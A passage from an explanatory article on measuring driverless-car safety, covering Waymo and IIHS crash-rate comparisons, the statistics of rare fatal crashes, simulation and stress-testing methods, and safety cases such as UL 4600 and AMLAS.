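1. They took all reports filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged the duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents away from public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. This left 736.
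3. They read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.
4. They compared those 64 with the crashes that police recorded for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, again without freeways.

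To correct for underreporting, Waymo's researchers add unreported crashes to the human total, whereas Teoh and colleagues remove minor crashes from Waymo's. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%).

Their results vary widely between cities. The intervals in this table are exact Poisson intervals calculated from their counts, assuming no uncertainty in the human baseline.

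| City | Waymo's crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human baseline | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more | 87% fewer to almost four times as many |

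The Austin figure rests on two crashes and is no evidence either way. One crash fewer would have turned 4% more into 48% fewer.

San Francisco needs more explanation, because Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the gap comes from which crashes are counted. When only injury crashes are counted, the data of Teoh and colleagues also show a reduction of about 75%, though from just five crashes. Another part probably comes from police records in California, which Waymo notes systematically miss crashes with only property damage and so lower the human baseline. The IIHS figures fit this explanation. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-recorded human crashes around San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, where the police threshold for damage is also lower ($300 against $1,000).

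Geography accounts for more of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove roughly within the city during those years. Waymo's baseline gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Its baseline for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains about 40% of the difference, and the rest depends on which streets and records one uses. Waymo's latest rate in San Francisco is still about 64% below the lower baseline after that baseline is adjusted for unreported crashes.

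Across all cities, the two sources nearly agree on the reduction in injuries, which is 81% according to Teoh and colleagues and 82% according to Waymo. The agreement is partly a coincidence. Waymo reports rates about two and a half times higher for both its own vehicles and human drivers, because it includes milder injuries and adds unreported ones. Teoh and colleagues also left out seven Waymo crashes with an injury status of "unknown". If someone was hurt in each of the seven, their reduction would be 72%.

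The headline figures differ mainly because the 68% figure covers crashes of all severities, while the 95% figure covers only the worst. They also cover different periods, since Waymo's cars drove four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles after the IIHS study period ended.

The weak point of the IIHS method is the judgement in its third step. Waymo reported 372 driverless incidents that passed the first two steps, and counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human baseline, so whether the cars look safer or more dangerous depends on which incidents are counted. But Teoh and colleagues would have had to reject about 140 crashes wrongly out of 308 for the difference to disappear. That many errors seem unlikely, since police involvement appears in the reports for 16% of the crashes they rejected and 68% of those they firmly accepted.

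Teoh and colleagues made their own judgements but relied on data from companies. Companies write the crash descriptions, and Waymo supplied the mileage, which other operators publish incompletely or not at all. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that the company's description didn't mention the airbag in at least 18% of crashes where one deployed. Teoh and colleagues avoided this gap by using a separate entry in the reports that records airbags.

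### Who hits whom, and who is in the car

Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of their total, against an expected 169. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had already found that Waymo's advantage was strong at intersections after 56.7 million miles, and found no type of crash in which it did significantly worse than human drivers.

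In most rear-end crashes involving a driverless car, the other driver runs into it. Jang compared crash types across all US operators, a method that doesn't need mileage data, and looked at rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Human drivers strike another vehicle as often as they are struck.

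A low ratio could hide a fault, because a car that brakes abruptly for no reason gets hit from behind. Somewhat reassuringly, Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they ran into human-driven cars. But this figure comes from 13 crashes, and its interval just includes no difference.

Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. Driverless taxis often travel empty, as 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were when they crashed. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 44% among occupied driverless cars, so Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

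Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. A city that wants fewer injured people can count an empty car as a benefit, unless the extra trips add enough traffic to cancel it. An engineer who wants to know how well the software drives should prefer an outcome that does not depend on occupants. Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

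The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this by arguing that its cars replace driving as it is, and Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison as legitimate. They add that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

Insurance claims are one way to strengthen the evidence, and they do not depend on police reports. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles and no bodily injury claims. Waymo reports that a second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment and fewer claims.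 Waymo took part in both studies, and outsiders can seldom repeat them because insurers hold most of the data.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet produces little evidence about them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made the best-known objection to relying on the road record. They calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the US average, which they put at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

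The calculation is short. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive far enough for this probability to fall to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

After n miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This limit falls to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles after 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

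Each fatal crash raises the limit. After one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, the expected number of fatal crashes at which the chance of seeing one or none is 5%. The table applies the same calculation to higher counts, assuming one death per fatal crash.

| Fatal crashes | Replaces the 3 | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles (per 100 million) |
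|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 2.86 |

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It does not publish deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so unless some are still among the "unknown" cases, there have been between zero and three fatal crashes. All four upper limits in the table are above 1.09, so on this test Waymo's record cannot yet show that its death rate is below the US average.

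The national average is a poor match, though, since it counts people killed on all roads, including freeways. In the IIHS data, which allow a closer comparison, human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's first four cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to be involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. The record would support a claim that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers if they had been in one or none, but not if they had been in two or three.

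That comparison is rough, because it leaves out Atlanta and does not weight the streets by Waymo's mileage, but it still shows that the claim depends on one or two crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. This proves little, because human drivers would have had an average of about 1.1 over the same distance, and none a third of the time.

Supporters of the road record reply that safety can be measured without waiting for deaths, because serious injuries are common enough. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would be expected to have 58 serious crashes but only about six fatal ones. The reply is reasonable as long as serious and fatal crashes decline together. They could fail to do so if a driverless car seldom crashed but didn't slow down at all when it did. Waymo's three serious crashes are too few to show whether this is happening.

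### Miles with a driver in the seat

Tesla publishes how many miles its customers drive between crashes while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. These figures measure how safely the car and its driver perform together, so they don't solve the mileage problem for the system alone, even though the total distance is very large.

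Suppose one system would crash every 10,000 miles without a driver, and its drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. A second would crash every 100,000 miles, and its drivers prevent 90%. With a driver on board, both crash once every million miles, about a third of the average US driver's rate of police-reported crashes. Without one, the first would crash at about 30 times that average rate and the second at about three times. Supervised crash rates therefore don't distinguish the two systems, and they make both look safer than human drivers.

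The driver's share also changes over time. The IIHS, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), points out that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Better software may therefore make drivers less attentive, as happened to the operator in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and if they use it mostly on easy roads, its record shouldn't be compared with an average over all roads.

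Waymo includes only driverless miles in its figures. Teoh and colleagues likewise excluded 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes because the cars were not driverless at the time. Driverless miles still involve some human help, because Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in confusing situations. The crash record covers the cars and these staff together, so a company that reduced its remote staff could not assume the record would stay the same.

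### Evidence that arrives after release

A developer can collect driverless miles only by putting driverless cars on the road. At Waymo's human baselines, the rule of three gives the distance that a new fleet would have to drive without a single crash of each kind to show that it does better than human drivers:

- about 0.8 million miles for injury crashes
- about 1.9 million miles for airbag crashes
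- about 14 million miles for crashes with a serious injury or a death

These distances are minimums, and any crash increases them. If the cars turn out to drive worse than humans, people on those streets will have borne the risk while the developer collected the evidence.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in each new city. Waymo's figures show 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, in which human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes. A count of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate almost twice the human baseline. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, the same count rules out a true rate above 37% of the baseline.

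A crash rate also leaves out dangerous acts that don't lead to a crash, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus, which Waymo's cars have done.

Waymo approves each new version of its software through internal tests and a safety case, then uses the crash figures to check whether that process worked. It does not treat its crash record as sufficient for release.

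## The view that constructed tests and simulation can stand in for miles

Most miles a fleet drives are uneventful. At the human baseline that Waymo uses, an injury crash happens about once every 265,000 miles, and evidence about deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. Supporters of constructed tests argue that a developer can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to arise by chance. In a simulator, engineers can have a child step out from behind a parked van a thousand times in one night, each time at a different speed and distance, then repeat the same tests on the next version of the software. They also get the results before any real child is at risk.

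How much the results are worth depends on which situations the engineers build and on how closely the simulator resembles the road.

### From a description to a test

Engineers usually specify a scenario at three levels of detail, which come from a German research project called PEGASUS. For a car that pulls out of a driveway, they might look like this:

1. The description is in words: another car pulls out of a driveway into the path of the automated car.
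2. The parameter ranges say what can vary: the automated car travels at 20 to 45 mph, the other car emerges when it is one to four seconds away, and a parked vehicle may block the view.
3. The concrete test fixes every value: 35 mph, 1.8 seconds, a parked van on the right.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used this scheme before it sent cars without drivers into San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Its engineers combined types of road user, positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls to describe possible situations. They removed combinations that fell outside the ODD or could not lead to a conflict, such as two cars turning right from opposite directions. Then they checked the list against crash databases, dashcam footage and Waymo's own driving logs. In the logs, scenes with more than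 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the Phoenix suburbs, so the engineers added tests in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road.

Most of these tests use sensor data that staff recorded on a closed track, with mannequins where a real person would be in danger. Engineers can then shift the other car in the recording to make the encounter tighter. They generate sensor data artificially for situations they cannot stage on a track, such as one involving a tram. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also lists logs from public roads as a source.

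Nobody can test every combination of parameter values, because ten parameters with five values each give almost ten million concrete tests for a single description. "Coverage" therefore has to mean something narrower, such as the share of descriptions with at least one test, or how densely the tests sample each parameter's range. Neither measure can show whether a description is missing from the list.

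Waymo checked for missing descriptions by comparing its library with events that nobody had designed. Reviewers took 419 cases in which a test driver took over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided with someone who behaved unexpectedly. The library had no counterpart for 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in new ways. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the library already covered most events, but a quarter is a lot to miss in a library that grew to over 13,000 tests. Engineers then added the missing events, so the library now covers all 419, and only the share missing from a new batch can show whether the gaps are closing.

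Waymo does not weight the tests in such a library by how often each situation occurs, so a pass rate cannot be read as a crash rate. Its engineers also favour tests of medium difficulty, because a test that an attentive driver would always pass or always fail does not help tell good driving from bad.

### Searching for failures

A fixed test library contains only situations that engineers have imagined or already met. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses the tests and looks for the most likely way the system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

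The program looks for likely failures because unlikely ones are too easy to find. In a city, as the Stanford researcher Anthony Corso put it in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), "you can always find some pathological situation" that ends in a crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as follows:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

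Here s is the state of the simulation at each moment, a is what the surroundings do next, and E is the set of states that count as failures. The program looks for the most probable sequence that ends in E, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop it runs:

1. The program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or noise in a sensor.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the car's software responds as it normally would.
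3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The program receives a reward, which is higher for probable disturbances and for reaching a failure, and learns from it which disturbances to try next.

For example, a crash that requires a pedestrian to run into the road as fast as an Olympic sprinter might have a probability of one in a billion. Another, in which she hesitates halfway across and the camera fails to detect her for half a second, might have a probability of one in ten thousand. The program should return the second, which is also the one engineers can do something about. The program doesn't need access to the software's internals, so it works on neural networks as well as ordinary code. Lee also describes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which helps engineers find what an update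 has made worse.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing often returns crashes that no car could have avoided, and that it keeps finding the same kind. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider variety of failures. Designers of other search methods must also choose what to search for. According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), some methods count any collision, even one that is the pedestrian's fault, while others look for the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

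When the program finds a failure, engineers can investigate it, but an unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Corso argues that confidence in a system grows the longer such a search runs without success, but this holds only if the program could find the failures that exist. The search also doesn't produce a crash rate, and which failure counts as most likely depends on the probabilities somebody assigned to the pedestrian's movements. Of the nine tools available when Corso's team surveyed the field, seven could only search for any failure, not for the most likely one.

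Testers can also corrupt what the car perceives instead of changing its surroundings, a technique known as fault injection. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights. In about half of them, a module placed between perception and control deleted, added, moved or delayed objects. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in those runs as in the others. The published coefficients imply that collisions rose from about 1.3% of crossings to about 3.9%.

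| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Real object missed | 5.20 |
| Part of the view blind | 4.92 |
| Objects drift to the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| Object that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Objects drift in a straight line | 1.46 (compatible with no effect) |

Unlike a detector's benchmark score, this method shows how much each kind of error affects the whole car. But the ranking in the table may not hold for other vehicles. Nascimento and colleagues deliberately used a simple controller, and their car collided in more than 1% of crossings even without injected errors, far too often for a car fit for release. They also chose how often the errors occurred, so the experiment measures how dangerous an error is once it happens, not how often a real detector makes it.

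### Making crashes likelier and correcting for it

To estimate a crash rate, engineers must account for how often each situation occurs. The straightforward method is to simulate encounters at random, with each type as frequent as it is on the road, and count the crashes. If the true rate is one crash per million encounters, seeing 100 crashes takes about 100 million encounters. Even for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that a relative error of 1% requires ten million samples.

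Importance sampling reduces this cost by making dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then giving each crash less weight. *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017) sets out the mathematics, which leads to this estimate of the crash probability:

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xₙ) × f(xₙ) / f\*(xₙ)

N is the number of simulated encounters, and xₙ describes one of them, for instance by the speed and gap at which another car cuts in. I(xₙ) is 1 if that encounter ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Such an encounter has probability f(xₙ) on the road and f\*(xₙ) in the simulation, so the fraction f(xₙ)/f\*(xₙ) corrects for the simulation making it more common.

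If the engineers make crashes 1,000 times more likely, they need only 100,000 encounters to see 100 crashes. Each crash counts for 1/1,000, so the weighted total is 0.1, and dividing that by 100,000 gives the same crash rate, one in a million. The statistical error is about 10% with either method.

The shortcut depends on knowing f. Suppose every crash comes from one hard case, a car cutting in very close, and engineers believe this happens once in 10,000 encounters. They include it in one of every ten simulated encounters and weight each crash by 1/1,000. If close cut-ins really happen once in 2,000 encounters, the correct weight is 1/200 and the true crash rate is five in a million, five times the estimate. More simulation will not reveal the error, because the wrong frequency enters every weight. To correct it, engineers have to observe more real traffic.

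The method can also fail when the engineers overlook a type of crash. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) requires that any encounter possible on the road remain possible in the simulation. This guarantees that the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can still be badly off. If half of the crashes involve motorcycles riding between lanes, and the engineers made only the other half likelier, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing no motorcycle crash in 100,000 encounters. They would then report half the true rate, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. In the remaining 5% of cases, one motorcycle crash would count as much as 1,000 of the others, and the estimate would jump to about ten times the true rate.

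The ideal f\* would contain only crashes, but constructing it requires the probability that engineers want to estimate, so they have to approximate it. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) did this for one manoeuvre by adjusting the behaviour of the car changing lanes. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues applied the idea to whole streams of traffic. They trained the surrounding vehicles to act dangerously only when it could matter, and drove a real car on a test track among these virtual vehicles. Their method still needs a realistic model of how often human drivers act dangerously.

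### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

A third method replays real crashes in simulation with the automated car in place of one of the drivers. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) covers the 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 that the researchers could simulate. Waymo's software replaced the initiator, the road user who made the first unexpected move, in 52 simulations, and the responder, who had to react, in 39.

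As the initiator, the software avoided every crash. This is a modest achievement, since a crash caused by running a red light does not happen if the car stops at the light. As the responder, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The outcome did not change in the other three cases (8%), because another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's later road record fits this pattern. There were far fewer injury crashes than expected at intersections, and almost half of the remaining ones were front-to-rear.

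Avoiding a crash that a drunk or distracted person had is a modest standard, so Waymo built a model of a better driver. It is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how it works:

1. Analysts mark the moment when the other road user starts to do something surprising and the moment when the danger has become clear.
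2. A formula based on recordings of real drivers turns the time between these moments into a response time. The more gradually the danger emerges, the later the modelled driver reacts.
3. The model then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² within about 0.3 seconds. The simulator also tries braking with a swerve to the left and to the right.
4. The best of the three outcomes counts as the model's result, although a real driver would have to choose one without knowing how it would end.

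Of the 39 responder cases, 16 required emergency braking or steering. Waymo's software avoided the crash in 12 of these and the model in 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model 84%. A difference of two crashes in 16 cases is too small to show which avoids more crashes in general. The result on severity is somewhat stronger, since the software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where the model crashed, mainly because the software reacted earlier.

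The collision-avoidance tests apply the same comparison to the library of over 13,000 scenarios. Waymo sorts them into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other party, and the software must do at least as well as the model in each group on both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed but do not give the counts. They concede that no car can beat the model in every test, so the software can pass a group while doing worse than the model in some of that group's tests.

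Waymo also decides how good the modelled driver is by adjusting its response time, and it sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated probability that a skilled driver could prevent a collision depends strongly on the driver model used.

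A more basic limitation is that the model starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car at the beginning of the conflict, so the comparison tests reactions but not anticipation. A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 made this limitation a public issue. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

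Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have responded to the setting, a street near a school at drop-off time with other children nearby. He also noted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

A rough calculation with the model's published braking values supports him. Braking a quarter of a second earlier is enough to explain the whole difference between 14 mph and 6 mph. But if the car had been travelling at 12 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, even the modelled human would have stopped in time. In this case approach speed mattered more than reaction time, but the comparison assumes the same approach speed for the car and the modelled human.

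Reconstructed crashes also contain only the mistakes that people make. Uber's car in Tempe kept changing its label for the pedestrian and discarding her previous positions. Human drivers don't fail that way, so no collection of human crashes would have prompted a test for it.

### Whether the simulator is right where it matters

All three methods usually run in a simulator, and critics object that it may be inaccurate in the very situations where someone could get hurt. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can do harm. If the simulator is easier than real driving, it hides real failures and gives false confidence. If it is harder, it produces false alarms, and engineers spend their time on faults the car does not have.

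Making the simulator look more realistic is not enough. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) examines whether the gap between simulated and real test conditions, including weather, can be measured and whether it changes the test's conclusion. Simulated raindrops might be the wrong size without affecting which pedestrians a detector finds, while a scene that looks perfect to a person might lack the smear on the lens that hides someone. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap and found that 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used more than one type of measure from among sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

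Supporters reply that developers can directly measure how well simulation agrees with track tests. Before each launch in a new area, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track with the same software and lets the car hit soft mannequins if it fails to stop. To guard against false confidence, Waymo requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track and the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one in most runs.

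These criteria are less strict than they look because the first compares only totals. If the simulated car hit the mannequin in five scenarios and the real car hit it in five different ones, the simulator would pass without predicting any collision correctly. The mannequins also represent only pedestrians and cyclists, so these runs do not check high-speed conflicts with other vehicles. Scores from Waymo's simulator typically vary by 1.5% or less between runs, but this repeatability does not rule out an error that recurs in every run.

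Since 2025, much of the new work has concerned learned world models, neural networks that generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's planned movement. As *ZYT-World* (2026) explains, the driving software plans a movement, the model generates what the cameras would then see, and the software plans again. This turns a recording into a closed-loop test. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes starting from a recording made shortly before a failure, so that engineers can reproduce the failure and check whether a later version of the software repeats it.

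The network that generates the images is itself trained on data, so it may be least reliable in rare situations. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) measured the effect on one planner by giving it real camera frames and then the simulation's versions of the same frames. The ends of the four-second plans differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99% of frames. The agreement is close, but the median does not show the worst cases, and the 1% may well include the moments when going and stopping were both plausible. The comparison is also impossible once the simulated car has left the recorded path, because no real images exist from there.

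The most direct comparison with the road comes from the carmaker Xiaomi. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that its simulator ranked six versions of the company's driving software in the same order as tests with real vehicles. The correlation was 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for braking too late. Two unrelated rankings of six versions would match exactly only once in 720 times, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. The strength of the correlation is much less certain, because with only six versions the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The figures come from the developer and cover two kinds of mistake.

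Even if a simulator ranks software versions perfectly, its crash rates may be wrong. Every version might, for example, crash half as often in the simulator as on the road. In research on robot arms, *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight control programs in a conventional simulator and in two world models. One of the world models had a correlation of 0.91 with the conventional simulator, yet it underestimated the success rates of the three best programs by 12 to 18 percentage points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated results with those of real robots and also found a strong correlation, but scores were slightly higher in the simulator, an error that would make a car look safer than it is.

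A developer with results like Xiaomi's has good reason to use its simulator to choose between two versions of its software. To claim a crash rate, the developer would also have to show that the simulator produces the right number of crashes in dangerous encounters, where real data are scarcest.

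## The view that evidence must be joined in a safety argument

Benchmark scores, crash records and simulated tests each leave a gap that more of the same evidence cannot fill. Many safety engineers therefore conclude that no single measurement can show a driverless car is safe. They want the developer to explain in a safety case how the evidence fits together, so that others can look for weak points.

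Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make this argument for trained components in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their group at the University of York has done much of the work on the subject. They argue that where an industry has no established practice, a developer cannot show safety by pointing to rules it has followed and has to explain why its own methods are enough. Builders of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft already write safety cases.

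Philip Koopman holds a similar view and led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists what it must cover, from hazard analysis and perception to maintenance, software tools and the behaviour of people near the vehicle. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test. Under each topic, it lists things that developers tend to forget. Developers must address some of these in every case but may leave out others if they give a reason. The case must also include safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show after release when a claim is no longer true. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the case.

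Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, count UL 4600 among the standards that set objectives and let developers choose how to meet them. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but two companies can comply with very different evidence. The value of a safety case therefore depends on the quality of its argument.

### From a test result to a claim about the car

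A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw this structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format that also has symbols for assumptions and for the context in which a claim holds.

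Bloomfield and colleagues add "side claims", which justify a step in the argument. Suppose a detector finds 93% of the pedestrians in the test images, and the developer concludes that it finds 93% of the pedestrians in the ODD. The side claim is that the images represent the ODD. If they don't, the step fails even though the score is correct.

The table shows a small safety case for a pedestrian detector in a driverless car. The top claim is that the car does not strike pedestrians in its ODD at an unreasonable rate. The detector has the same requirement as SMIRK: in 99% of five-frame sequences, it must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame.

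| | Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stated number of strikes per million miles is a reasonable limit. | Crash records of human drivers on the same roads | Should drunk drivers count? |
| 2 | Analysts have found the ways in which the car could strike a pedestrian. | Hazard analysis | Did they consider people who have fallen? |
| 3 | On the test images, the detector meets its requirement. | Test result | Are the labels correct? |
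| 4 | The test images represent the ODD. | Comparison of the images with records from the ODD | Do they include wheelchair users? |
| 5 | Nobody used the test images for training or tuning. | Data log | Did both sets come from the same drives? |
| 6 | The detector works in the car as it did in the test. | Tests on the car's own computer | Did engineers shrink the model to fit? |
| 7 | If the detector meets its requirement, the car stops in time. | Track and closed-loop tests | Was the road wet? |
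| 8 | If the detector misses someone, another part of the car prevents the strike. | Tests of a second sensor | Can both sensors fail together? |
| 9 | The car stops safely when conditions leave the ODD. | Tests in fog, snow and roadworks | Does the car notice in time? |

The benchmark score supports only claim 3, and only if the developer has kept the frames in order. Claims 4 to 6 extend the result from the test images to the detector in service, and claims 7 to 9 extend it to the whole car.

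A rough calculation shows how much the rate of pedestrian strikes depends on claim 8. Suppose that once every 1,000 miles the car meets a pedestrian it would hit unless it braked. In the worst case, the detector never finds the pedestrian in the 1% of sequences where it may fail. The car would then strike ten pedestrians per million miles, more than two and a half times Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes of every kind. If a lidar independently found 99% of the people the camera missed, the rate would fall to one strike per ten million miles.

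The safety of the car would then depend largely on whether the camera and the lidar fail independently, and heavy rain can impair both at once. A developer could report excellent scores for each sensor without mentioning the assumption of independence, but would have to state it in the safety case.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the York group's method for building the part of a safety case that covers an AI component. Developers work through its stages as they build the component, and at the end of each stage they fill in a template that adds a piece to the argument.

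| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the component, the vehicle and its surroundings, and the safety requirements the component has to meet, whatever technology it uses |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in terms that engineers can measure on a trained model, with a check that nothing got lost in translation |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data and reasons for them, three separate data sets (for development, internal tests and verification), and a log of how the team made them |
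| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and the results of the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and mathematical proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | A list of assumptions about hardware and surroundings, results of tests in the complete system, and arrangements for monitoring |

Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a stop-sign detector. In stage 1, they derive three requirements that make sense only for a particular car, based on its speed, its brakes and the number of signs it will meet. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At ten frames a second, the second requirement permits a false stop sign about every ten seconds, so the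 decision software must be able to ignore isolated detections.

In stage 2, the team translates all three requirements into a benchmark-style score, a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This common measure combines missed objects, false detections and how well the boxes fit. The simplification is risky because a detector could reach 0.90 with very few false detections but too many missed signs. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and say that the team has to show that the chosen minimum guarantees the three original requirements.

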